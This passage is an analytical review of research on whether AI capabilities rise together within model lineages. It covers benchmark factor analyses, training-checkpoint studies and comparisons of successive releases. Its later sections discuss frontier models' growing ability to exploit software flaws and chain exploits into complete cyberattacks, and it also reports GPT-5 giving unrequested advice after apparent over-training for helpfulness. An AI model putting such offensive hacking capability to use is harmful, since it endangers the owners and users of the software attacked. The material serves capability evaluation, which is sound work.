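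The first column of results supports the lineage claim, because size reliably raises a general factor that contributes to every score. But the effects of the chat template, which are strongly positive for instruction following and negative for MuSR and GPQA, are evidence against it. If a new model had ten times as many parameters as the old one and was also the first in its lineage to have this kind of instruction tuning, then with loadings of 1 it would gain 2.57 on IFEval but lose 0.16 on MuSR, where post-training would more than cancel the gain from size.

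The effect on MuSR is less certain than the effect on IFEval, because its reliability is only 0.47. Hardy and colleagues suggest that techniques for following instructions might harm looser kinds of reasoning. A simpler explanation may be that the chat format makes some questions harder to answer. Many models tuned for chat with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback also use a chat template. The chat-tuning category has an effect of −0.84 on the IFEval factor, but a model in both categories would have a combined effect of +0.98, so the negative number doesn't mean that chat training makes models worse at following instructions.

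Raw scores rose less consistently with model size. The average slope was positive, but slopes varied with the benchmark, contributor, architecture and type of post-training, and this variation was nearly as large as the average slope. If the slopes followed a normal distribution, about one in seven would be negative. Adjusting for the same features also changed the ranking at the top. Of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1%, only one was still in the top 1% on the general factor, though about 90% remained in the top tenth.

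Hardy and colleagues warn that their estimates come from observational data and are not causal. Their equation for the factors also adjusts for contributors rather than families, which weakens the lineage claim. One contributor might submit fine-tunes of both Llama and Qwen, and a hundred contributors might submit fine-tunes of the same Llama model. The estimated effect of size therefore still includes some differences between families, such as better training data in families with larger models.

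### Holding the base model fixed

A stricter comparison uses only models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, or base model. Fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B, for instance, share its pretraining text, size and architecture, so these can't explain why one scores higher than another. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues worked out the base model for 3,360 entries on the same leaderboard in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025).

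They ran a separate principal component analysis for each of the eight most common base models and compared the three main dimensions. Five base models, all from the Llama 3 and Qwen families, had almost the same dimensions, at most 0.03 apart on a scale where 0 means identical. The other three, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, were between 0.23 and 0.36 away from those five. Gemma and Mistral were close to each other, 0.05 apart.

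This result challenges the assumption, shared by all four methods above, that loadings are the same across model families. If a capability affects benchmarks differently in Gemma than in Llama, a single set of loadings will describe at least one of them badly. In another test, Jin and colleagues hid some scores of Qwen2.5-14B fine-tunes and then estimated them. Their estimates were more accurate when they used data from other fine-tunes of that base model than when they used the whole leaderboard, even though the leaderboard has far more models.

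The evidence is not conclusive, because these differences come from fine-tuning, and the loadings might be more alike for changes in size. Qwen2.5-0.5B is also so small that many of its fine-tunes may be close to guessing on the harder tests. Still, three of the eight popular base models are exceptions, which is enough reason to check for common loadings in each lineage.

### Inferring which skill improves another

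Jin and colleagues also tried to find out whether improving one capability causes another to improve. Their statistical model has two parts:

scores = G × capabilities

capability = weights × earlier capabilities + its own source of variation

G, which converts capabilities into benchmark scores, is the same for every base model. The order of the capabilities is also the same, though the weights can differ. To estimate the order, the researchers looked within each base model for independent sources of variation that could combine to produce the scores. They then tried every ordering of these sources and kept the one that came closest to a single chain for all the base models.

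The method worked best after Jin and colleagues dropped Qwen2-7B, leaving more than 1,500 fine-tunes of four base models. The first capability corresponded most closely to BBH, the second to IFEval and the third to MATH Level 5. They conclude that general problem-solving improves instruction following, which in turn improves advanced maths. The link from instruction following to maths was stronger in the Qwen models than in the Llama models.

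For this order to be causal, several assumptions have to hold:

- **The same scoring rule.** Each capability must affect the benchmarks in the same linear way in all four base models.
- **No loops.** If instruction following improves maths, maths cannot also improve instruction following.
- **Independent sources.** Whatever directly changes one capability must not directly change another.

The last assumption is the hardest to defend, because people who fine-tune a model often mix instruction exercises with maths problems, and a better mixture would be a common cause of gains in both. The method tolerates small departures from independence, but this practice could produce a large one. Even when all the assumptions hold, many versions of the capabilities fit the data equally well, each with a different mixture of the earlier ones. The researchers chose the version that best matched individual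 benchmarks.

The order also depends on the choice of base models. According to an online summary with the same title (2025), the researchers repeated the analysis with two more base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The link from instruction following to maths remained, but the first capability became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, so its supposed effect on instruction following is not robust.

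Jin and colleagues tested that link directly by fine-tuning four base models on about 500 examples of IFEval instructions. Accuracy on IFEval rose greatly in all four. On MATH Level 5, accuracy rose from 23% to 28% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 29% to 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, stayed at 5% for Llama-3-8B, and fell from 13% to 12% for Gemma-2-9B. The causal order should apply to all of these models except Gemma. It predicts an improvement in Llama as well as the Qwen models, so the experiment supports it in only two of three cases. Jin and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models may have gained because they already had mathematical ability and became better at giving answers in the required form.

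The same study compares each base model with the average of the general-purpose instruction-tuned models built from it. These figures are more informative for the lineage claim because they cover one actual step in a lineage. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Base model | IFEval | MATH Level 5 | BBH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +41 | +6 | +5 | −3 | +3 | +2 |
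| Qwen2.5-7B | +28 | +10 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +46 | +26 | +3 | −8 | −4 | −4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +41 | +4 | +6 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Instruction following and maths rose in all four cases, while GPQA fell in all four and MuSR fell in three. The smaller falls could be due to chance, since the leaderboard has only about 1,200 GPQA questions and 700 MuSR questions. The eight-point fall for Qwen2.5-14B is harder to attribute to chance, and that model also had the largest gains in instruction following and maths. The pattern agrees with the effects Hardy and colleagues estimated for the chat template, but both studies used the same leaderboard, so they don't confirm each other independently. A change in format could also explain part of both results.

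The descriptive reading is therefore doubtful for fine-tuning, which raised these models' scores a lot on some tests and lowered them slightly on others. The general capability seems to come mainly from pretraining. Jin and colleagues found that BBH scores followed an S-shaped curve as pretraining compute increased, and that fine-tuning changed them little on average.

### Different sizes are not successive versions

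Comparing models of different sizes in one family helps identify causes because a larger model improves without new work on each skill. If its scores rise on every benchmark, size is a plausible cause. But a larger model also learns more from the training exercises used for the family. If the developer included thousands of coding problems and nothing designed to teach persuasion, size might improve coding partly by helping the model learn from those problems. The slope of coding scores against model size would then be weak evidence about the slope for persuasion.

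Comparing sizes also leaves out what changes between generations, such as the new training text and methods that separate Llama 3 from Llama 2. Sloth puts those differences into each family's starting level. Maia Polo and colleagues note that this level absorbs hidden factors such as data quality and post-training. Cai and colleagues' framework does the same with its family terms. Both methods treat much of what changes between two generations as a difference between families, like the difference between Llama and Qwen.

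Researchers could recover some of this information by subtracting Llama 2's family terms from Llama 3's. The result would estimate how much each skill improved beyond the effects of model size and the amount of training text. It would cover only the skills on the leaderboard, which has no test of persuasion or hacking.

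## Skills tracked through a single training run

The checkpoints of one training run provide the cleanest observational test of the lineage claim. They share a developer, an architecture and a parameter count, so none of these can explain a difference in scores, and their order is certain. If the developer shuffles the training text at random, two checkpoints differ mainly in how much of the same mixture the model has learned from. The change between them is therefore close to a general improvement without new work on any particular skill.

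Commercial developers rarely publish checkpoints, so this research relies on open projects. The main current ones, OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI and Apertus from a group of Swiss institutions, release both their checkpoints and their training data. An older project, Pythia, did much to start this kind of research in 2023 with models of between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed over 1,400 checkpoints from Pythia and other series. Early in training, every model's predictions resembled those based on the frequencies of single words, then of two-word phrases, and then of longer and longer phrases. Very different models can therefore develop in the same way, but predicting the next word is very different from a skill such as coding.

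The training recipe can also change within a single run. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) follows a model through five stages of pretraining. The first uses general text, the second adds question-and-answer and instruction data, and the third introduces records of agents carrying out tasks. If the model becomes a better agent in the third stage, the new data may be the reason. The evidence is clearest when all the checkpoints come from one stage.

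### Ordinary benchmarks rise at different speeds

*ZGCM-1* (Jiyan He, Guang Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for 54 checkpoints from the general pretraining of one 7-billion-parameter model. Scores on all eleven benchmarks improved between the start and the end. The table shows five of the benchmarks, in per cent, with each figure averaged over five checkpoints.

| Benchmark | Start | About 1 trillion tokens | About 2.5 trillion | About 4 trillion |
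|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 26.4 | 48.3 | 56.9 | 59.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 11.5 | 38.6 | 57.1 | 59.1 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 13.7 | 28.3 | 36.5 | 43.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 25.0 | 56.1 | 69.7 | 75.9 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 50.7 | 66.0 | 66.1 | 69.0 |

The lineage claim holds here as a description, but progress in one skill is a poor guide to how fast another improves. Between the second and third columns, school maths gained 18.5 points while WinoGrande barely changed. In the last period, school maths gained only 2.0 points, yet programming gained 7.1, almost as much as before. The researchers tested most skills with only 50 to 200 questions, so small differences mean little, but the fall in school maths gains from 18.5 points to 2.0 is too large to dismiss.

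The result also gives some support to the causal reading, since more training raised all eleven scores. But the researchers chose a training mixture that included code and mathematics, and a skill that the text barely covered might not have improved. The order of the text also matters. In a small experiment, the researchers trained two models on the same mixture, one in random order and one with ordinary prose arranged from simple to complex vocabulary. The second model was far better at predicting code and slightly better at predicting mathematics, but slightly worse on text from three general benchmarks.

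In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested about 20 checkpoints each of OLMo, Pythia and other models on 91 simple tasks, such as copying a string, translating a word or doing two-step arithmetic. They recorded when each model's accuracy on a task first passed 80%. Copying came early, then changes such as turning "run" into "running", then translation, with harder tasks last. The order was much the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs. The correlation between Amber and Crystal was 0.87, although one had trained mainly on ordinary language and the other on a mixture with much more code.

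A shared order may reflect difficulty rather than a shared cause, since easy tasks will reach 80% before hard ones in almost any model. Liu and colleagues removed some of the effect of difficulty by instead recording when each task reached 80% of that model's own best score, and the average correlation fell to 0.50. They suggest it also fell because a weak model can reach most of its own best score without really being able to do the task.

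Skills can also decline during a run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracks induction, a mechanism that lets a model continue a repeated sequence by finding what came next the last time. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the induction score rose to 0.93 and then fell to 0.36 late in training. The model is tiny and the ability very basic, but much larger models also lose and regain some behaviours.

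### Sudden swings in OLMo 3 and Apertus

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces six tests of whether models solve a problem properly or follow a shortcut. In each test, the two approaches give different answers.

| Test | Example | Shortcut | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answer | Examples label praise as "negative"; the model must label a favourable review | Positive | Negative |
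| Repetitive answer | Every example has the answer 83; the model must solve 89 = 73 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answer | The examples have the answers 1, 2 and 3; the model must work out 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Truthy answer | The examples are obviously true or false; the model must judge whether silver conducts electricity better than copper | False | True |
| Intuitive answer | A bat and ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more; the model must price the ball | $0.10 | $0.05 |
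| Multi-hop persona | The examples give facts about an unnamed historical figure; the model must name that person's doctor | None set | The doctor's name |

They ran the tests on OLMo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus at 8 and 70 billion. All the checkpoints came from general pretraining on randomly shuffled text, so a change in the training recipe could not explain the results. The models also trained on 9 to 90 times the standard recommended amount of text for their size, so they were not simply undertrained.

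On one version of the successive-answer test, OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call this switching mode-hopping and found it in both series and on all six tests. Meanwhile, scores on ten ordinary datasets, including maths problems and general knowledge, stayed stable. Larger models avoided the shortcuts more often, while OLMo3-7B scored near 0% on one letter-counting task throughout.

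Several checks make it unlikely that measurement noise caused the swings:

- **Smoother scoring.** The swings remained when the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, instead of counting right and wrong answers.
- **One more training step.** A single extra step hardly changed the behaviour, even with a high learning rate, so the checkpoints were not balanced on a knife edge.
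- **Merging checkpoints.** Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

The persona results are less reliable. OLMo3-32B identified Hitler about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onward, while its accuracy on follow-up questions swung between 20% and 95%. But each persona has only five test questions, so different answers to three or four of them could produce the whole swing.

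Wen and colleagues think that general methods and shortcuts compete for a model's limited capacity, and that which one the model uses depends on its recent training text. They continued training one OLMo3-32B checkpoint on text selected to favour one or the other, and its behaviour settled in the intended direction. This supports their explanation, though they ran the experiment on only one version of one test.

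### How far the swings extend to broader skills

If a model switched between general methods and shortcuts on every dataset at once, its scores on different datasets would rise and fall together. Wen and colleagues measured this within-lineage correlation for pairs of datasets over the same checkpoints. The average correlation was usually low, but higher in the larger models.

On the flipped-answer test, results for two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, correlated at only 0.43. The correlation between judging sentiment and identifying a topic was near zero. But results for paraphrased versions of the same reviews correlated strongly. Random error would have weakened that correlation too, so the low figures for different datasets seem to reflect real differences in behaviour.

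These tests are too narrow to show much about whether coding, persuasion and hacking rise together. At 2.19 trillion tokens, OLMo3-32B stopped using subtraction when the examples suggested an easier pattern. It could probably still subtract, since its scores on ordinary maths problems held steady. The low correlations reflect how models respond to different shortcuts, and broad skills could still improve together over the whole run.

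The tests still helped predict a broader result. Wen and colleagues picked two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one from 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well on the tests and one from 4.9 trillion that did consistently badly. They gave both the same post-training in maths, then tested them on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%, where guessing would give 25%. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final checkpoints from pretraining and from mid-training, a later stage with more specialised data. The extra training had improved the model's maths but not its ability to transfer that improvement to science.

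That is weak evidence against the lineage claim, because the researchers chose the two checkpoints for being extreme and GPQA has only a few hundred questions. It is stronger evidence that the usual scores can hide differences between checkpoints. *No Second Run* (2026) also reports that a checkpoint's scores before post-training do not fully predict how well it can perform afterwards. In that study, HumanEval scores depended on the test format, and the format that gave the best results changed during training. A rising score can therefore mean that a model has become better at programming, or only that it handles one test format better.

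### How noise hides a shared improvement

Even when two skills rise together, the change correlation (the correlation between their gains) can be low. For example, He, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVChat*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-Omni, a model that understands sound and video, to hold better video conversations. They scored the original model and 50 checkpoints, taken every 20 steps, on three sets of conversations. Two sets were synthetic, and volunteers or staff recorded the third.

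All three sets measure much the same skill, and their scores rose together. Scores on the two synthetic sets had a correlation of 0.98 across checkpoints, but the changes in those scores from one checkpoint to the next had a correlation of only 0.29. Those two scores moved in the same direction in 31 of 50 intervals, which could easily happen by chance.

Random error explains how this can happen. If one checkpoint gets a lucky score, the gain before it looks too large and the gain after it looks too small. Each measured gain contains the errors of two scores:

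measured gain = real gain + new error − old error

Suppose two tests measure exactly the same skill but have independent errors of equal size. The correlation between their measured gains will then be

V / (V + 2E)

where V is the variance of the real gains and E is the variance of the error in one score. For example, a skill might improve by 20 points over 50 intervals, or 0.4 points each time, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points in both the real gains and the errors. V and E are then both 0.25, so the gains correlate at 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33. The levels correlate at about 0.99, because an error of half a point is tiny beside a rise of 20.

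Averaging several checkpoints before calculating the gains reduces the error and gives the skill more time to change. In the example, if the real gains in different intervals are independent, averaging blocks of five checkpoints raises V to 0.85 and lowers E to 0.05. The correlation becomes 0.85 / 0.95, or 0.89. He and colleagues found a similar pattern.

| Checkpoints in each average | Change correlations in OmniVChat | Change correlation in the invented example |
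|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 to 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.91 to 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.97 |

A low correlation between changes in coding and persuasion would therefore not by itself refute the lineage claim, since changes on two tests of the same skill can also correlate weakly. Researchers with two tests of each skill can correct for this by dividing the correlation between the skills by the square root of the product of the two same-skill correlations. If changes in coding and persuasion correlated at 0.20, and changes on each skill's own two tests correlated at 0.29, the corrected figure would be about 0.69. The correction is unreliable with few checkpoints, and it assumes that the tests' errors are independent. A temporary fluctuation in the model could break that assumption by affecting both tests at once, which would make the correlation too high.

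High correlations over long blocks also need caution. Many learning curves rise steeply and then flatten, so gains in two unrelated skills could correlate because both are large early and small later. With blocks of ten, He and colleagues had only four gains to compare.

A model's benchmark scores can fluctuate between checkpoints by as much as the gains that researchers want to measure. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge spanned 1.7 percentage points across its last 30 checkpoints. They recommend averaging across checkpoints. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes a scoring method that accounts for how difficult and informative each question is for a model at its current level. Compared with scoring a random selection of questions, it cut the variation between checkpoints by roughly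 half to nearly nine-tenths, depending on the benchmark.

### The missing comparison of broad skills

No published study appears to have calculated a correlation matrix or done a factor analysis of broad skills, such as coding, maths and persuasion, over the checkpoints of one training run. Liu and colleagues compared the timing of many simple skills. Wen and colleagues calculated correlations over checkpoints, but between datasets within the same narrow test.

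*The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares models trained on different mixtures of text. Among models with 240 million parameters, scores on many benchmarks were negatively correlated, so a mixture that improved one skill often harmed another. Related benchmarks had higher correlations among models with 1 billion parameters, possibly because larger models have more room for several skills at once. These correlations compare results across mixtures, so skills could still rise together as a model continues training on any one mixture.

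*CapTrack* (2026) measures how post-training changes many aspects of a model's behaviour. Across models and training settings, the median absolute correlation between changes in any two aspects was only 0.21. The few strong correlations mostly involved style, such as longer answers and heavier formatting. Without knowing how well two tests of the same ability would have agreed, it is hard to tell how much of this apparent independence is due to noise.

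None of these comparisons includes persuasion or hacking, although anyone can download the OLMo 3 and Apertus checkpoints and test them. Persuasion would be harder to test than exam knowledge because an unfinished model is poor at holding a conversation. Researchers could give each checkpoint the same brief fine-tuning before testing it, as the ZGCM-1 team did when it tracked instruction following and maths through mid-training.

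## Skills tracked across successive releases of one lineage

Successive releases can differ in size, training text and post-training all at once, unlike checkpoints of one training run, so comparing releases rarely shows why a skill improved. But releases are the models people use, and comparing them is the most direct way to check the descriptive reading of the lineage claim.

### Broad gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5

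*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and GPT-5 (released in August 2025), in ten areas of mental ability taken from a standard theory of human intelligence. Each area is worth up to 10 points, and a well-educated adult should score about 100 in total.

| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | +7 |
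| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | +30 |

Seven scores rose and none fell, so the descriptive reading is broadly right for these two models, but the gains were very uneven. General knowledge had little room to improve because GPT-4 already scored 8. Reasoning and working memory both started low, yet reasoning gained 7 points and working memory gained only 2.

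The table is weaker evidence for the causal reading. A model that takes in only text scores zero on hearing however capable it becomes, so OpenAI had to build that skill deliberately. Long-term memory storage means retaining what was learned in one conversation for use in later ones. A finished model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, so OpenAI could improve every other skill without changing this score.

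The comparison also skips every release between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A skill could have dropped at one release and recovered at the next, and the table would show only a gain.

Anthropic's recent models show a similar mixture. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 "across the board", with the largest gains in coding, computer use and long pieces of office work. Yet Opus 5 makes up facts slightly more often, despite being more accurate overall. Both can happen if the new model declines fewer questions. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, one model gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. A successor that gets 70 right and 23 wrong, and declines 7, knows more but also makes more false statements.

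### A fall hidden by the average

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well 49 models from eight families, released over 24 months, supported someone in distress, a skill that ordinary benchmarks leave out. GPT-5.5 played a person dealing with grief, loneliness or a similar problem, and each model replied over three turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the replies from 1 to 10 on nine qualities, such as naming the person's feelings accurately and remembering what they had said.

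One of the nine qualities was advice restraint, which means not rushing to give advice when the person wants to be heard. It fell by 2.44 points from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 3.17), while the average over all nine fell by only 0.32. That average is a net loss of 2.88 points across the nine, most of it from advice restraint. Gains in other qualities offset part of the decline, such as a 0.56-point improvement in bringing up earlier remarks at the right moment.

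Huang and colleagues then added an instruction to reflect and validate the person's feelings, and to give advice only if asked. GPT-5's score for advice restraint rose by 3.46 points to 9.32, higher than GPT-4.1 had scored without the instruction. GPT-4.1 gained only 0.75, which could be chance. GPT-5 could evidently still withhold advice, but it had become more inclined to solve the problem. Across a larger set of conversations, it offered unrequested advice almost twice as often as GPT-4.1. Huang and colleagues hypothesize that OpenAI had trained it too hard to be helpful.

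Whether this counts as a fall in skill depends on whether skill means what a model does by default or what it can do when asked. GPT-5 would have been a worse listener than GPT-4.1 in a counselling app, but a test of its capability would have found no loss. Comparisons of persuasion between releases could go wrong in the same way, since a new model might argue less forcefully by default and still be more persuasive when a user asks it to be.

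The size of the effect is uncertain. The instruction raised GPT-5's score by 1.67 points when GPT-5.4 did the rating and by 1.50 when GLM-5 did, about half the increase in Claude's ratings. AI ratings also correlated only moderately with human ones, at about 0.40 with the self-ratings of people who had given support in 64 real conversations.

Falls this large also seem to be rare. Huang and colleagues examined 26 pairs of consecutive releases, and the next-largest fall in advice restraint was 0.47 points, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. OpenAI's models later recovered most of the loss, though GPT-5.4 still scored 0.65 points below GPT-4.1. Because the study covered so many releases, it gives better evidence of how often regressions happen than a study of one surprising pair could.

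Ratings of emotional support were more strongly correlated with a model's generation than with its size. Among 15 Qwen models from four generations, the rank correlation was 0.80 with generation and 0.57 with the number of parameters. At about 30 billion parameters, the rating rose by 3.07 points from the oldest generation to the newest.

### A difference between models that disappeared within them

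Huang and colleagues also used differences between models to infer how a single model changes, and then found that the inference was wrong. They had compared three reasoning models with other models from the same developers.

| Reasoning model | Comparison model | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | GPT-5.4 | −2.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.92 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B | −2.74 |

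In each pair, the reasoning model scored at least about two points lower, so the researchers concluded that reasoning harms emotional support. But the paired models also differed in other ways. For example, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 are considerably older than the models they were compared with, and later generations tend to do better on this test.

Huang and colleagues then tested 11 models that have an optional reasoning mode, with the mode on and off, using the same parameters and scenarios. With reasoning on, three models became significantly better and none became significantly worse. Qwen3.5-27B gained 1.51 points. The average gain was 0.17, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.57. They withdrew the earlier finding.

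The three pairs all showed large differences in the same direction, but those differences did not predict what happened when reasoning was switched on and off within a single model. However, switching reasoning off does not undo the training that taught a model to reason. That training could have made o3 worse at listening in both modes, and the experiment would not have detected it. The experiment does rule out, at least on average, a large harm from reasoning itself.

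### Other skills that fell between versions

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested whether new versions of a model keep the correct judgments of old ones. They asked models to grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared the results with grades that people had given. They used two sets of instructions, one for grading the passage directly and one for checking it against a list of questions, and kept both the same from version to version.

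With the direct instructions, 28.0% of judgments went from right to wrong between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini. Yu and colleagues describe this as a share of the older model's correct judgments, but it must be a share of all judgments, because overall accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points. GPT-4o Mini was right 56% of the time on one collection of queries and 60% on the other, so GPT-5 Mini was wrong on nearly half of the judgments that GPT-4o Mini had got right.

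With the list of questions, only 11.5% of judgments went from right to wrong, and overall accuracy rose from 39% to 45% on one collection and from 50% to 51% on the other. Anyone who used only one set of instructions would have reported either a sharp drop in accuracy or a modest improvement, depending on which set they used.

Much of the collapse seems to have come from a change in how GPT-5 Mini used the grading scale. Its grades correlated with the human ones almost as well as before (down from 0.61 to 0.56 on one collection and from 0.55 to 0.54 on the other). It could still tell a more relevant passage from a less relevant one, but it picked the exact human grade less often. Smaller updates did less damage. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% of judgments made with the direct instructions went from right to wrong.

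The evidence on other skills comes from smaller samples. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) gave models a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and asked them to fill in another as that person would. They checked whether traits that correlate in people also correlated in the simulated answers. The newest of three 70-billion-parameter Llama models did worst on every measure. It got the direction of the correlation right for 71% of questionnaire pairs, compared with 93% for each of the older two.

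The test had only 14 pairs, so that is a difference of three pairs. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 71% on the same 14 pairs but 83% on a larger set of 139, so the Llama result could easily be noise. Lee and Wang conclude only that users should check each release instead of assuming it has improved.

Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, asked models to find faults in engineering requirements, the statements that specify what a system must do. GPT-4o typically found none of the faults that experts had identified, while GPT-5 found 47%. Later GPT models found fewer than GPT-5: 27% for GPT-5.1, 40% for GPT-5.4 and 30% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus improved from 3% in version 4.1 to 10% in 4.5 and 33% in 4.7.

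This set had only 13 requirements, and GPT-5.5's results ranged from 13% to 63% over repeated runs. GPT-5 also beat the later GPT models that Shefa and colleagues tested on a second set, which makes its lead more credible. But part of its advantage over GPT-4o came from objecting more often in general, since it also flagged 24% of the sound items, compared with 15% for GPT-4o.

In all these tests, the right answer depends on human judgment. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so developers can train more directly for mathematics and coding than for listening, grading or reviewing a specification. That may be why these last three skills improve less reliably. The studies also gave each release the same instructions. This is realistic for users who switch models without changing their prompts, but it can make a new habit look like a lost ability.

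### Hacking skill in the Claude models

Hacking is the power-relevant skill with the best record across releases. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 83% in April 2026 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 67% and Sonnet 4.6 65%. On CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can complete a whole simulated attack, the success rate was 16.6% for Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5.

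Anthropic released Opus 4.8 after Mythos Preview, so when the three models are put in order of release, the score fell and then rose. Opus and Mythos are different tiers, and within the Mythos tier the score has only risen. But Mythos Preview had no predecessor in its tier, so its lead over Opus 4.6 reflects both a new generation and possibly a much larger model.

External testers also found a jump. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

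Most of the hacking benchmarks test whether a model can exploit flaws, which means using them to make a program do something it shouldn't. Epoch AI found clear evidence of a leap in this skill, but no clear evidence of one in finding flaws. Companies that used Mythos Preview reported far more flaws than before, but they were also spending much more to find them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, learned of only one minor flaw from Mythos Preview, and their lead saw no sign that it searched better than earlier tools.

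### Where the hacking skill came from

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic attribute Mythos Preview's hacking abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy rather than explicit training. If they are right, the model is a striking example of the causal reading. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), Beren Millidge, who works on post-training language models, suspects instead that Anthropic trained it directly on cyberattacks during post-training. He calls this highly speculative and has no inside information.

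Millidge first argues that hacking is well suited to reinforcement learning, because there is an enormous amount of open-source software to practise on and it is much easier to check whether an attack worked than to devise one. Anthropic had also already built the necessary practice environments for coding. Millidge then points out that the gains were huge in hacking, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas. In Millidge's view, larger pretraining runs bring broad but modest gains, and a spike in one skill usually means that a developer worked on that skill.

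The pattern of gains is weaker evidence than it seems, because every step of an attack must succeed. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a ten-step attack 11% of the time, while one that does so 95% of the time will complete it 60% of the time. A moderate general improvement could therefore look like a sudden leap in hacking. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were most concerned that Mythos Preview could combine separate exploits into complete attacks, which is where this effect would be largest.

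Mythos Preview's jump in hacking may have been roughly in proportion to its gain in general capability. Anthropic calculated that the model was also 5.8 points above the earlier trend on the company's index of general capability, where the trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year. That puts it about five months ahead of trend in general capability, compared with seven months in hacking on Epoch AI's index. The indices use different tests and models, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the difference is well within the uncertainty of the seven-month estimate.

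Opus 5, a later model, provides some evidence for each side. Anthropic did not specifically train it for hacking, and attributes any skill it has to general gains. Opus 5 was better at hacking than Opus 4.8, as the causal reading predicts. But it was well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, even though it matched or beat Mythos 5 on many other tests. Anthropic found a similar gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. So something besides general capability, as those tests measure it, helps the Mythos models hack.

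Direct training or size could explain this. The tests may also understate how much more capable Mythos 5 is in general. In biology and chemistry, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, but Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model.

Epoch AI also distinguishes an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, from the much stronger version that partners received in April. The early checkpoint could already attempt full hacking tests, so it had presumably finished pretraining. If so, post-training produced much of the final skill. That agrees with part of Millidge's account, but it is unclear whether the post-training consisted of cyberattacks or of ordinary programming.

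Anthropic would need to disclose the post-training tasks to show that the model's hacking skill was a by-product of learning to program. A model "not explicitly trained" to hack could still have done thousands of exercises in finding and fixing security flaws, which is close to the same skill. Publishing hacking and coding scores for a series of checkpoints would also help. If hacking improved along with coding while the model practised only ordinary programming, Anthropic's explanation would be correct.

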